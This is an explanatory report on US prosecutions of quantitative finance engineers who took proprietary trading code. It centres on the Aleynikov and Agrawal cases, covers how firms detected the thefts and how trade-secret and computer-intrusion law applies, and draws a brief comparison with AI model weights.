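# Theft of proprietary trading code by quantitative finance engineers

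## Trading code, the firms that own it and the law that protects it

Trading code is the source code of an automated trading system, the human-readable instructions a computer follows to watch a market and trade in it. Banks, hedge funds and specialised trading firms spend years writing this code and guard it closely. Since 2009, US prosecutors have charged several of their employees with taking it, often as they left to join a competitor. The two leading cases are those of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, and Samarth Agrawal, a trader in the New York office of the French bank Société Générale.

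Both worked in high-frequency trading (HFT), in which computers make decisions and place orders in fractions of a second, many times a day. Firms publish little about their methods, and *Algorithmic Trading Review*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a "secretive community" in which implementation details are hard to find. Court papers from the theft cases are therefore among the better public descriptions of real systems, though much of the information in them comes from prosecutors and the firms that lost the code, who had reason to stress its worth.

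### From a price to an order

An exchange keeps an order book for each security, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then usually by time of arrival. The exchange continuously matches buyers with sellers from this list and sends trading firms a stream of data about the orders.

At the firm, that stream first reaches a gateway, a program that holds the connection to the exchange and translates its messages. Packt's *Making a trading system trade with exchanges*, part of a textbook on building such systems, treats gateways as the most important components because nothing gets in or out without them. An order book builder then assembles the messages into the firm's own copy of the order book, which gives the trading programs the current state of the market.

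The next component is the signal, also called an "alpha", which is a formula or model that predicts a short-term price movement. *Algorithmic Trading Review* gives a very simple example, in which the system averages a share's price over the last 60 minutes and buys if the current price is above that average, on the theory that rising shares tend to keep rising. Commercial signals are much more elaborate and often concern how one price relates to another. Agrawal's group practised index arbitrage, profiting from brief price differences between related securities, such as a stock index future and the shares that make up the index.

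Other models then use the signal to work out how much to buy and whether the trade will cover its costs. They compare the prediction with the risk the firm already carries, with fees, and with how far the firm's own order will move the price. If the trade still looks worthwhile, execution code chooses an exchange and a type of order. A market order takes the best price on offer, while a limit order sets the worst price the firm will accept. The system might send a limit order to buy 100 shares at no more than $50.11. The order goes through the gateway to the exchange's book, and if someone is selling at that price, the trade is done. Afterwards the firm compares the price it got with the price when it decided to trade, and looks for ways to narrow the gap. The fastest systems execute a trade in under a thousandth of a second.

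Most of the steps in this chain involve no prediction. The code that decides what to trade contains the signals, while the code that brings in data, sends orders and keeps everything running through the day is infrastructure. Prosecutors made the same distinction in the Aleynikov indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Aleynikov* (2010), which separated Goldman's "Platform" from its trading algorithms. In *The People v. Sergey Aleynikov*, the 2018 opinion of New York's highest court, Judge Fahey writes that a senior Goldman employee at a later trial divided the code into connectivity, "business logic" and infrastructure. The "business logic" contains the signals, and the other two parts are infrastructure in the broad sense used here.

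Infrastructure is useful to a thief because it takes a long time to write and much of it will work at other firms. The engineer who designed Goldman's order book builder testified that the job took a year and a half to two years, and that the program did not depend on Goldman's other code, so another firm could easily use it. A signal can be far more compact. In an affidavit in *United States of America v. Yihao Pu*, the FBI agent Walker (2011) wrote that Citadel, a Chicago financial firm, "aggressively" discouraged its staff from writing plain-language summaries of its models. Citadel also regarded the bare numbers its signals produced as secret, because a competitor could work backwards from them to the formulas.

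Whether the infrastructure or the signals matter more probably depends on what the taker already has. Yihao Pu, the engineer in that case, later pleaded guilty to taking trade secrets from Citadel and from an earlier employer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum Concerning Defendant Yihao Pu* (2015) quotes a 2009 post on an anonymous blog in which Pu called infrastructure a "main barrier to entry" to the business. That is true for someone starting a firm, but an established competitor already has working infrastructure and would have more use for the signals.

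### What the code is worth, and for how long

Société Générale spent years and several million dollars on the two trading systems in the Agrawal case. Trades made with them brought in more than $10 million in revenue in each of 2007, 2008 and 2009, according to Judge Raggi's federal appeal opinion, *United States v. Agrawal* (2013). A small group can earn such returns because working code can trade many securities all day without many more people. Goldman's larger system earned "many millions of dollars" in profit a year, according to prosecutors. Parts of it came from the Hull Trading Company, which Goldman bought in 1999 for about $500 million, though that price covered the whole business and not just the code. A newcomer starting from nothing would need roughly $10 million and two years, according to court documents cited in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *U.S. v. Aleynikov* (2011).

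Code is also only part of what makes a trading firm fast. Pu's first employer placed its servers as close as it could to the exchanges' machines in New Jersey and Illinois so that its orders would arrive sooner, an advantage that someone who copies the software does not get.

Firms don't sell their trading signals, and Goldman never licensed any part of its trading system. A signal is worth most to a firm when no one else has it, so selling it would reduce the seller's own profits. If a share is briefly too cheap, the first buyer pushes the price up, which leaves less profit for the second. A Citadel managing director told the FBI that anyone trading on the firm's signals, even one person at home, would be competing for the same trades and could "limit or eliminate" its profits.

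Infrastructure does not use up an opportunity in this way, and some firms do sell it. Pu's first employer, which prosecutors called Company A, sold its infrastructure code to a financial firm in 2010 for $6 million in cash plus $10 million in payments scheduled up to 2014. Before the Aleynikov trial, Judge Cote (2010) noted in *United States of America v. Sergey Aleynikov* that the government expected to prove that trading firms could buy high-frequency systems on the market. The common claim that firms never sell their trading code is therefore true of signals and many complete systems, but not always true of infrastructure.

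Trading code also loses value over time, because its predictions stop being profitable as markets change and competitors find the same patterns or exploit them faster. The senior Goldman employee testified that the firm stayed competitive by "constantly investing in and updating" its software. It is harder to say how quickly the code loses value. Citadel's managing director expected its current strategies to earn profits for "months and years" with only minor modifications. That estimate may be generous, since it came from the alleged victim in a document meant to justify a criminal charge, and it still assumes that someone keeps making the modifications. Even small ones can be risky. *Algorithmic Trading Review* warns that a minor change to one variable in a trading system can have a catastrophic effect on its performance. Whoever has a copy outside the firm gets no more updates from the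 people who wrote the code, so they must be able to maintain it themselves.

### Who has access, and why rivals want them

The people in these cases were insiders, meaning their jobs gave them legitimate access to trading code or the systems that held it. Some could see much more than others.

Developers have the most access to a firm's trading code. A developer at Goldman could check code out of the firm's central repository, change it, test it locally and merge it back into the version that ran in the market each day, so copying source code was a normal part of the job. Aleynikov had access to all of the high-frequency system's source code, although he worked on infrastructure and was never responsible for the trading algorithms.

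Quantitative researchers, many of them with doctorates in mathematics or physics, devise the signals and may not see the finished code. Agrawal started at Société Générale as a quantitative analyst, designing indicators for a system whose code he was not allowed to see. Traders run a system from day to day. When the bank promoted Agrawal to that role, a supervisor had a programmer put the system's code in a folder that Agrawal could open. Pu's job at Citadel fell between research and programming. He debugged strategies, helped with the logic for placing orders, and had access to a folder of data about the firm's signals. IT staff look after the computers and can often see what everyone else is doing on them. At Citadel, someone in IT noticed the unusual amount of data in Pu's user profile.

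Competitors want these engineers because they have already seen a working system. Teza Technologies, the Chicago start-up that hired Aleynikov, had no equipment, exchange connections or trading software at the time. According to Gibbons Law Alert's *U.S. v. Aleynikov*, its founder wanted a system within six months, though building one usually takes years. Teza offered Aleynikov about $1.2 million a year, when he had been earning $400,000. Tower Research Capital, a New York hedge fund, offered Agrawal more than $500,000 in salary and bonuses, plus a share of the profits from the systems it wanted built.

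Firms can legally pay engineers for their experience, and the industry depends on this. Legal trouble starts when an engineer also brings the old employer's files. One witness told the New York jury that a developer at a start-up who could consult Goldman's code "would have the answer in the back of the book".

### Trade secrets and the statutes

Firms rely mainly on trade-secret law to protect this code. Under the federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret can be almost any business or technical information, including formulas, programs and codes, however the owner stores it. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

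Trading code easily fits this definition. To keep its code secret, Citadel used access cards and security cameras, limited employees to the parts of the code they needed, disabled the ports on office computers and had staff sign non-disclosure agreements. The third part of the definition changed slightly in 2016, when the "others" went from being the general public to people who could themselves profit from the information. In this business those people are other trading firms, so a technique that competitors know but the public doesn't now has a weaker claim to protection.

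Trade-secret law does not give a firm a monopoly on an idea. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, so a competitor who finds the same signal by studying market prices has not stolen it. An owner must also identify more than what its software achieves. The law firm Willkie's *Seventh Circuit Drills Down on Defining a Trade Secret Under the DTSA* (2026) reports on a civil case in which a federal appeals court rejected a description of a program's functions because it did not explain how the program performed them. The court thought the underlying source code, rules and algorithms were most likely to be the secrets.

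Prosecutors have used three main laws against people who take trading code. The Economic Espionage Act (EEA) of 1996 made trade-secret theft a federal crime. Its section 1832 covers commercial theft and carries up to ten years in prison, while section 1831 covers theft meant to benefit a foreign government and carries up to fifteen. The National Stolen Property Act (NSPA) makes it a crime to move goods worth $5,000 or more across state or national borders knowing they are stolen. New York State's offence of unlawful use of secret scientific material requires a "tangible reproduction" of the secret.

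In a criminal case, the government brings the charge and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison. A firm can also bring a civil suit, in which it need only show that its claim is more likely true than not. It can win money or a court order, for example to return the files or stop using them. Firms have long sued under state law, and since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 they can also sue under federal law. Criminal and civil cases can run at the same time. Citadel was already suing Pu when a court order in that suit, on September 29, 2011, allowed it to examine one of Pu's hard drives. The FBI's criminal complaint followed twelve days later.

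AI companies hold a secret that can be compared with trading code: their model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model. An employee who left with them would, like Aleynikov and Agrawal, be taking something valuable that they had access to through work. How far the comparison holds depends on whether stolen weights would be as useful to their new holder as stolen trading code, and for as long, and on whether the laws that courts have applied to the code would also cover weights.

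## What Aleynikov and Agrawal did

Both thefts took place in New York in June 2009. On Friday, June 5, Aleynikov uploaded a large part of Goldman's trading code to a server in Germany. On Saturday, June 13, Agrawal printed more than a thousand pages of Société Générale's code and carried them home in a backpack. Federal juries convicted both men. Appeal judges later overturned Aleynikov's federal conviction and upheld Agrawal's, partly because Aleynikov had taken electronic files and Agrawal had taken paper.

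### Aleynikov's move to Teza

Aleynikov, who had emigrated from Russia in 1990, joined Goldman in May 2007. He wrote infrastructure code for its high-frequency trading system, including part of its connection to the NASDAQ exchange. By 2009 he was the highest paid of the 25 programmers in his group, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in his federal appeal, *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). The New York Appellate Division's opinion in a later state appeal, *People v. Aleynikov* (2017), put Goldman's 2009 profits from high-frequency trading at about $300 million.

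In April 2009 Aleynikov accepted an offer from Teza, the Chicago start-up, to build the infrastructure and exchange connections for its planned trading system. The package was worth roughly $1.2 million a year. In the indictment in *United States v. Aleynikov* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2010), prosecutors broke it down as a salary of about $300,000, a guaranteed bonus of about $700,000 and a share of profits worth about $150,000. In late May, while Aleynikov was still at Goldman, Teza's founder emailed him and other new recruits to remind them of the six-month deadline.

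Prosecutors saw the deadline and the money as a motive. Teza's owner later testified that he had not hired Aleynikov in the hope of getting Goldman's code, but conceded that he had offered Aleynikov a far higher salary than any of his other programmers.

### The upload

Goldman tried to keep source code inside its own network. A programmer working from home could log in and see the office desktop, but the files stayed on Goldman's machines. The firm forbade programmers to email code to themselves, and its security software generally blocked websites where programmers store code, but it didn't block one in Germany. Aleynikov opened an account there and later told the FBI that he had picked the site because it wasn't blocked.

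Aleynikov's last day was June 5. At about 5:20 p.m., shortly before his leaving party, he ran a program he had written called "backup", which copied files from Goldman's code repository and compressed them. According to the indictment, the program had two settings. One copied much of the infrastructure, some of the trading algorithms and files from his own directory, while the other copied only the code that connected the system to exchanges. He used both, encrypted the resulting files and uploaded them.

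Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of source code. Goldman's investigators found one transfer of just over 13 megabytes and another of just over 4.5 megabytes, according to Judge Fahey's opinion for the New York Court of Appeals in *People v. Aleynikov*. Together, the transfers were about the size of a handful of phone photographs.

To hide what he had done, Aleynikov then deleted the encryption program and the compressed files, and backdated the copying program to make it look two years old. He also removed the relevant commands from his "bash history", the computer's record of what he had typed. According to the New York Appellate Division, he admitted to the FBI that he had erased the material because he knew he had broken Goldman's security rules, although a programmer might have had an innocent reason to delete the history, since it contained the encryption key.

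He downloaded the files to his home computer in New Jersey that evening and again several days later. He copied some of them to other computers and a flash drive.

Aleynikov had probably taken code before June 5. Goldman's monitoring system had recorded another large upload on June 1, and prosecutors alleged that he had run the same program from home on June 4. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Former Goldman Sachs Computer Programmer Found Guilty in Manhattan Federal Court* (2010) that he had emailed himself thousands of code files while at the firm. Prosecutors also alleged in the indictment that he had copied code to a portable media player in 2007.

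These earlier transfers are less certain than the one on June 5, and a state jury could not agree on a charge about June 1. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal dates the start of Aleynikov's uploads to about two months before he left Goldman, roughly when he accepted Teza's offer, which suggests that he was collecting code for the new job. But if he was already taking code home in 2007, when Teza did not exist, the habit began before he had any plan to help a competitor, although taking the code broke Goldman's rules whatever his motive.

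### How Goldman found out

Goldman's security staff noticed the transfers in late June, about three weeks after Aleynikov left, while reviewing a report from the firm's monitoring system. They traced the transfers to his work computer. He had edited the command history stored there, but Goldman's network had kept a backup, which contained the commands he had used to send the files and the one he had used to delete those commands from the history. Goldman contacted the FBI.

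Some of the code had already reached his new employer. On June 9 Teza had opened an account on a website where selected users could share source code, and later that month Aleynikov put trading software in it. On July 2 he flew to Chicago for meetings at Teza, carrying a laptop and a flash drive that held portions of Goldman's code. FBI agents arrested him at Newark airport when he flew back the next day, four weeks after the June 5 upload. Teza dismissed him immediately.

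German police later found the server and removed its hard drives. Aleynikov had deleted his command history, but the account's username, "saleyn", was easy to link to him because he also used it for his personal email.

### Aleynikov's own explanation

Aleynikov agreed to talk to the FBI without a lawyer. At first he said he had taken only files of open-source software, which anyone may use and change. When the agent's questions showed that the FBI knew about his command history, he said he had transferred more files than he intended. In a signed statement, he said he had wanted to collect open-source work he had dealt with at Goldman to look at later. He compared this to rereading an old college paper, and insisted that he had not shared Goldman's proprietary information with anyone.

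Part of this is plausible. Goldman's system did contain open-source software, and the Second Circuit accepted that some of it was in the upload. Taking code to a new job also seems to have been common. WatersTechnology's *Aleynikov's Ripple Effect* quotes the writer Michael Lewis, who reported that Wall Street programmers routinely took code they had worked on until Aleynikov went to jail for it. That custom did not give anyone permission, but it makes the idea that a programmer could copy his old work without planning to sell it more believable.

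The files Aleynikov copied are harder to explain, because many more of them contained Goldman's proprietary code than open-source code. Prosecutors alleged that he had also written the copying program to collect algorithms for valuing stock options, which he had never developed or maintained. A wish to revisit his own work would not explain collecting those algorithms.

His claim that he had shared nothing looks the weakest. At Aleynikov's state trial in 2015, Navin Kumar, who had designed Goldman's order book builder, examined the software Aleynikov had put in Teza's account. He recognised roughly a dozen design decisions he remembered making. An analyst from the District Attorney's office compared the two sets of code and found only minor changes. The defence did not argue at that trial that Aleynikov had copied only open-source code.

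There is much less evidence that Teza benefited. The state trial judge found no evidence that Aleynikov had tried to sell the code, that Teza had hired him because of it, or that Teza had earned any income from it. Higher courts later restored the guilty verdict that this judge had set aside, but doing so did not require them to find that Teza had profited. Aleynikov had been at Teza for less than a month when he was arrested.

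### How Agrawal got the code

Agrawal's theft lasted longer than Aleynikov's, and he did more to help the firm that wanted to hire him. The high-frequency group at Société Générale had two index arbitrage systems, DQS and ADP. Agrawal joined in early 2007 as a quantitative analyst working on DQS, and could not see either system's code.

After his promotion to trader for DQS in April 2009, Agrawal spent several hours a week with its programmers. On June 12 one of them, Richad Idris, gave him the folder of DQS code that his supervisor had asked for. Idris had mistakenly included the code for three other systems, including ADP, which Agrawal had no authority to see.

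He was already looking for another job. Earlier that month a recruiter had passed on feedback from an interview with a different competitor and advised him to tell employers clearly that he had proprietary information. On June 8 he met representatives of Tower Research Capital and told them that he had a "complete understanding" of one of the bank's two strategies and could help them build something "very similar", according to Raggi. He got the DQS code four days later.

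The bank had set up the computers that could open this code so that nobody could copy it to a disk. Agrawal instead pasted the code into Microsoft Word documents, named "0.doc", "1.doc" and so on, and printed them. He did this at the office on Saturday, June 13. Staff had to tell a supervisor about weekend visits, but he told nobody, as ITBusiness.ca reported from the criminal complaint. Surveillance cameras recorded him putting what looked like printouts into a backpack, according to Finextra's *SocGen trader charged with stealing HFT code*. He took the pages to his apartment in Jersey City and met Tower's partners again three days later.

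### Tower's offer and the second system

Tower offered Agrawal more than $500,000 on July 10. Softpedia's *Former SocGen Employee Found Guilty of Trade Secrets Theft* gives the figure as $575,000. He was to receive 20 percent of the profits for a copy of DQS and 10 percent for any copy of ADP. The ADP share gave him a direct financial reason to take code for a system he had never been in charge of. He had that code only because of a colleague's mistake.

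Agrawal accepted informally in August but did not tell the bank. He wanted more experience with its systems and expected a bonus in October. During August and September he printed hundreds more pages, mostly ADP code, and took them home. By then the FBI had arrested Aleynikov for a similar theft. Agrawal kept meeting Tower's partners and assured them he could find out whatever he still needed to know about the bank's systems. Someone from Tower recorded at least one of these conversations.

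In the week before he resigned, Agrawal deleted the Word documents and the ADP files from the bank's computers. He gave notice on November 17, saying he wanted to go back to India and start a trading firm there. His managers tried to keep him by assuring him that his next bonus would be several times larger than the $130,000 he had received for 2009, ITBusiness.ca reported.

After resigning, Agrawal spent several months on paid leave, during which he could not work for a competitor. Trading firms often require this so that a departing employee's knowledge is out of date before a rival can use it. Agrawal spent part of the time briefing the programmers who would write Tower's versions of DQS and ADP. He gave Tower detailed handwritten descriptions of the system he wanted, including mathematics from the bank's code. Dominic Thuillier, the programmer who had written DQS, later described some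 of these notes as "pseudo code", a simplified version of the program in ordinary language. A competent programmer could use such notes to rebuild the method without opening the bank's files.

### Agrawal's arrest and defence

FBI agents arrested Agrawal at home on April 19, 2010, the day he was due to start at Tower. They found thousands of pages of code in his apartment, indexed and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, arranged in folders on his desk. He admitted to an agent that he had printed the code and taken it home without telling his supervisors.

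It is less clear how Société Générale found out. Softpedia reported that the bank discovered the breach in the months after Agrawal resigned and alerted the authorities, but the appeal opinion does not explain what first raised suspicion. The FBI was investigating him before the arrest. An agent had used a court-authorised device to log his phone calls, according to a news report that a forum user posted (ASusilovic (2010), in *U.S. Charges Ex-SocGen Man Over HFT Code Theft*).

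The bank had evidence much earlier. It monitored people who used the code, and Courthouse News reported that the bank's surveillance cameras had captured the printing. This evidence later helped the prosecution, but it didn't prevent the theft, and Agrawal went back for hundreds more pages in August and September.

At his trial in 2010, Agrawal admitted taking the printouts and sharing some of the information with Tower to help him get the job, but he denied that he had meant to steal the code when he took it home. He said that a supervisor had asked him to work at home on combining parts of DQS and ADP, and that he had decided only later to use the code for himself and Tower. The head of his group testified that such a project would have made no sense because the systems were "totally distinct". Agrawal's account is also hard to believe because he had offered to build Tower a similar system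 five days before he printed the first page.

### The two cases side by side

Both firms had blocked the obvious ways of taking code out, but Goldman's filter didn't block one website, and Société Générale, which stopped people copying code to disks, let Agrawal print it. Neither man had to break into anything, though Agrawal had no right to the ADP code.

Teza and Tower stood to gain different things. Much of what Aleynikov took was infrastructure, which suited a start-up like Teza, but he also uploaded some trading algorithms. Tower wanted to reproduce two trading strategies that were already making money for a competitor.

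Agrawal probably gave away more of what made the code valuable than Aleynikov did, because he spent months explaining the systems to the people who were going to copy them. He took the code itself on paper, and Tower may never have needed the printouts. Aleynikov had only a few weeks at Teza, but he put code there that its programmers could use directly.

| | Aleynikov | Agrawal |
|---|---|---|
| What he took | More than 500,000 lines of Goldman's code, including much of the infrastructure and some trading algorithms | Code for DQS and ADP, Société Générale's two index arbitrage systems |
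| Medium | Encrypted upload to a German server, then copies on his own computers and a flash drive | Thousands of printed pages |
| Over how long | Main upload on June 5, 2009, with alleged earlier transfers going back to 2007 | June to September 2009 |
| For whom | Teza, according to prosecutors; he said he wanted open-source files for himself | Tower; he said he formed this plan only after taking the code home |
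| How the firm found out | Staff saw the transfers in a monitoring report and recovered his commands from a backup | First clue unclear; the bank reportedly discovered the breach after he resigned |
| Time from main or first known taking to arrest | Four weeks | Ten months |
| Use by a rival | He put a lightly changed version in Teza's shared account; the state trial judge found no evidence that Teza earned income from it | He gave Tower's programmers notes based on the code; the appeal opinion describes no finished system or trades |

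## How code left other firms, and when access becomes taking

Aleynikov and Agrawal had permission to open most of the code they took, and their employers still had all of it afterwards. Ordinary theft is easier to recognise because the owner no longer has what was taken. Copying is not a clear sign of theft either, since developers copy source code every day for work. To decide whether an insider has stolen code, one therefore has to look at where the copy went and whether the employer had agreed to that.

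### What counts as taking

In this report, an insider takes code by putting or keeping a copy somewhere the employer does not control, without the employer's permission. The copy might be a file on a personal drive, an attachment in a private email account or a printout. A copy that stays on the firm's own machines does not count, because the firm can still inspect it, delete it and shut the employee out. Some firms let people work on code at home. A programmer with an approved copy on a laptop has not taken code, but keeping that copy after leaving the firm would be taking it.

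Reading code unrelated to one's job may break the firm's rules, but it isn't taking, because every copy stays where it was. Using the code to trade or to build a rival system usually comes after the taking and causes most of the damage.

Section 1832 of the EEA makes similar distinctions. It covers copying or sending a trade secret without authorisation and, separately, possessing one while knowing it was obtained without authorisation. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone used the secret, but they must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the offence would harm the owner. An employee can therefore take a file, in the sense used here, without committing a federal crime, perhaps because the contents were not secret or because he had no plan for them.

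### Reading beyond the job

Kang Gao became an analyst in 2010 at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund that managed $21 billion by 2014. The fund later alleged in a lawsuit that he had viewed code unrelated to the trading models he had worked on. InvestmentNews' *The new Wall Street insiders* (2014) reported that, according to the fund, he said he had looked "out of curiosity". Two Sigma confronted him, but he was still working there at least seven months later.

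According to Two Sigma, he kept using his home computer to view material he had no right to see, and repeatedly emailed confidential information to his personal account, including research on trading in China and a new method for improving models. In January 2014 he flew to Britain for an interview with a competing hedge fund. Two Sigma also alleged that he looked up court cases about employees who had stolen trade secrets.

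Gao resigned on February 5, 2014, after Citadel offered him a job. His exit interview six days later was secretly recorded for the Manhattan District Attorney's investigators and ended in his arrest. Citadel withdrew its offer the following week. A grand jury indicted him on 11 felony counts. Reuters' *Former hedge fund analyst indicted in NY for trading model theft* described the counts as concerning the theft and copying of secret information. He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer argued that the material was not proprietary or rested on common ideas.

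If the allegations are true, Gao took the research he emailed to himself. Only looking at code is different from taking it, and Two Sigma seems to have thought so too, since it responded to the first viewing with a warning and went to prosecutors only later.

A good objection to drawing the line here is that reading can do as much harm as copying. A signal may be short enough to remember, and an analyst who understands a formula can write it down again at the next firm. Dave Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told InvestmentNews that good traders used to carry their strategies from firm to firm and "nobody seemed to care about that". He thought prosecutions had become easier because the same strategies now exist as stored code.

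A definition based on copies misses the person who memorises a formula. But a definition that included reading would also catch many employees who were just trying to understand how their firm's systems worked, and it would be very hard to tell them apart from people memorising code to take it. Firms can deal with the problem more directly by limiting who can open the files, as Citadel did.

### Copies outside the firm

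Most of the other cases involve copies of code or strategies that left, or nearly left, the employer's systems. Jason Vuu and Glen Cressman were traders in the Manhattan office of Flow Traders, a Dutch firm, and both resigned in March 2013. Prosecutors said that between August 2011 and August 2012, Vuu emailed himself strategies from several trading desks and code for the firm's trading platform. Law360's *Flow Traders Software Theft Case Headed For Trial* (2014) reported that he did so seven times. Cressman allegedly emailed himself strategies twice in December 2012, according to the District Attorney's announcement, reproduced in *Stole Secret Scientific Stuff?*.

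Prosecutors alleged that Vuu planned to start a trading company with Simon Lu, a college friend who had never worked at Flow Traders. Lu's lawyers replied that Lu had told Vuu to look at the source code only if the firm allowed him to see it openly, and that Lu had built part of the planned platform from a free program he found online. Cressman's lawyer said his client's files were only spreadsheets with nothing sensitive. In July 2014 a judge found the grand jury's evidence sufficient for both cases to go to trial, but did not rule on whether the men were guilty.

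Lu's free program is relevant to whether anyone used the code, and Cressman's spreadsheets are relevant to whether there was a secret at all. Neither defence is a denial that files went to a private account.

The amount of material taken varies widely. In 2017 federal prosecutors charged Zhengquan Zhang, a computer engineer at the trading firm KCG, with stealing its trading code. An FBI official quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that he had "misused his access" and removed more than three million files of data and computer code. That is far more than Vuu's seven emails, but a file count is a poor guide to what a competitor could do with the material, because one file containing a working signal may be more useful than a million files of old market data. Aleynikov's main transfers totaled less than 20 megabytes.

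Dmitry Sazonov may not have taken anything in the sense used here. He had worked for 13 years as a software engineer at Susquehanna, a Philadelphia-based trading firm that continually offers to buy and sell options. Markets Media's *Ex-Susquehanna Engineer Arrested For Trading Code Theft* (2017) reported that, according to the criminal complaint, he began gathering source code for a new trading platform in February 2017. He had just learned that his supervisor had resigned, and he feared losing his own job. He attached the code to two draft emails addressed to a personal account, but Susquehanna dismissed him and had him escorted out before he could send them.

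He then kept asking for the personal files he had left on his work computer. In April he came to the firm's New York office to collect them. An FBI agent posing as an employee handed him a disk, and he was then arrested. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to steal the code. The charge fits the alleged facts because he had done nearly everything needed to send the copies out, but they had never left Susquehanna's control.

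In 2015 an English court convicted Ke Xu, a quantitative analyst at the London firm G-Research, of taking confidential material about its trading strategies. G-Research also took Pierre Allain to court, a departing quant who had accepted a job at Citadel. The firm had placed him on 12 months' paid leave because of what he knew about its strategies. Allain denies any wrongdoing, according to City A.M.'s *The compromising iPad photos that dragged a London quant trader to court*.

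### Copies kept and copies used

Yihao Pu, the Citadel engineer, kept code from one employer and copied data from the next. He first worked for "Company A", a trading firm in Red Bank, New Jersey, that his lawyers later identified as Tradeworx. In March 2010, the day before he resigned, he downloaded thousands of its files and copied them to a personal hard drive, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Analyst Sentenced To Three Years In Prison For Stealing Trade Secrets*. That month he also signed a non-disclosure agreement with Citadel, where he started in May.

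At Citadel, Pu had permission to use a folder of data about the firm's signals, but his agreement allowed him to use confidential information only as his duties required. Walker wrote that none of those duties involved copying signal data to outside storage or trading on it, but Pu did both. He copied thousands of files containing the numbers that the signals produced. Sahil Uppal, a colleague who had also worked with him at Company A, sent him three more files in the summer of 2011.

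Most people accused of taking code have gone to work for a competitor or planned a company of their own. Pu fed Citadel's data into an automated system that traded currency futures through his personal account, and he lost $40,000, according to Justia's *United States v. Pu* (2016), a summary of his sentencing appeal. Genuine signals from a successful firm were not enough to make him a successful trader. He lacked Citadel's staff and exchange connections, and he was still trying to reconstruct the algorithms behind the numbers.

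His guilty pleas matched how he had taken material from each firm. He admitted unlawfully possessing a trade secret from Company A and unlawfully copying one from Citadel. His lawyers, Gurland and O'Brien (2014), stressed that he had taken source code only from Company A. The Citadel material was data, which trade-secret law also covers.

Citadel began investigating on August 25, 2011, when someone in its IT department noticed how much data was linked to Pu's user profile. Managers and lawyers questioned him the next day. He said he had copied only academic papers and music to his phone. He then began wiping his hard drives, and a friend threw six of them into a canal outside Chicago. A diver recovered them a few days later.

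Investigators looking for Citadel's files also found source code that seemed to belong to Pu's previous employer, Company A, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Citadel Employee Arrested for Theft of Financial Firm's Trade Secrets* (2011). He had copied it about a year and a half earlier. That theft appears to have come to light only because he was caught taking files from Citadel.

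### How firms notice, and what they miss

Most of these employees used access that came with their jobs. Passwords and entry cards do little to stop someone whose work requires the files from taking them. Gao and Agrawal are partial exceptions, since Gao allegedly looked at models outside his work and Agrawal received the code for a second system because of a colleague's mistake.

These cases also tend to involve a departure, though the timing varies. Pu copied Company A's code the day before he resigned. Sazonov allegedly started copying code when he thought he might be fired, and Gao was interviewing elsewhere during the last weeks of his alleged viewing. But Vuu sent his first email 19 months before he left Flow Traders. A firm that checked only the weeks before a resignation would have missed all seven of his emails. Pu also traded on Citadel's data while he still worked there.

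Computer records helped expose several of the thefts, but usually after the code was gone, as with Aleynikov and Pu. Société Générale filmed Agrawal on camera, but he still returned for more. In all three cases, the firm had useful evidence before anyone acted on it.

These cases are known only because someone noticed something and went to the authorities or to court, so they don't show that monitoring catches most thefts. A thief who copied a small amount and never drew attention would not appear among them. The sample probably overrepresents people who moved large quantities of data or left an obvious trail. It may also exaggerate the link between theft and resignation, because firms tend to look most closely at people who are leaving.

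In 2006 Two Sigma sued Jianjun Qiu, a former software developer, accusing him of stealing its property and fleeing to China. The two sides settled in less than three months without publishing the terms. Justice Jeffrey Oing, the New York judge in Two Sigma's later suit against Gao, said none of the other suits he had handled over trade secrets and client lists had led to an indictment. He asked whether the fund was going "over the top" by having Gao jailed.

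Whether a case becomes criminal may depend partly on the firm. Gao's lawyer, Marc Agnifilo, told InvestmentNews that companies go to prosecutors because it costs less than a lawsuit and puts far more pressure on the employee. Two Sigma replied that it had reported Gao's actions but that the decision to charge him belonged to the District Attorney. The public record shows how some thefts happened, but it can't show how common they are or what share firms detect.

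### Why computer-intrusion law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against breaking into computers. It applies to people who enter a computer without authorisation and to those who "exceed" their authorisation, which the Act defines as using permitted access to obtain information they are not entitled to obtain. At first sight, this describes an employee who opens the firm's code to take it to a competitor.

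Prosecutors accepted that Aleynikov had permission to use Goldman's computers and open its source code, but argued that he exceeded that permission by copying the code for a purpose Goldman had forbidden. Judge Cote dismissed the charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in September 2010, before his trial. In her view, the Act applied only if a person had no right to access the information, though other laws might cover what he did with it afterwards.

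Federal appeals courts were divided on the point for years. Pattishall (2016), a Chicago law firm, listed decisions from eight of them. The courts covering New York, Virginia and California read the Act narrowly, as Judge Cote had. The other five read it more broadly, including the Seventh Circuit, which covers Chicago and had held in 2006 that an employee who turned against his employer could lose his authority to use its computer. The same conduct by an insider might therefore have been a federal computer crime in Chicago but not in Manhattan.

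The Supreme Court settled most of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. He was allowed to use the database for police work, and he knew this search was not police work. The Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, and that searching those he is allowed to open does not become a crime under the Act because his motive is bad.

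Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, compared access to a gate that is either up or down. She relied mainly on the wording of the Act, but also pointed out that employers often say work computers are for business use only, so under the broader reading an employee who read the news at work could become a criminal. In dissent, Justice Thomas argued that permission to use someone else's property is normally limited to certain purposes. A valet, for example, may drive a customer's car to a parking space but may not take it for a joyride.

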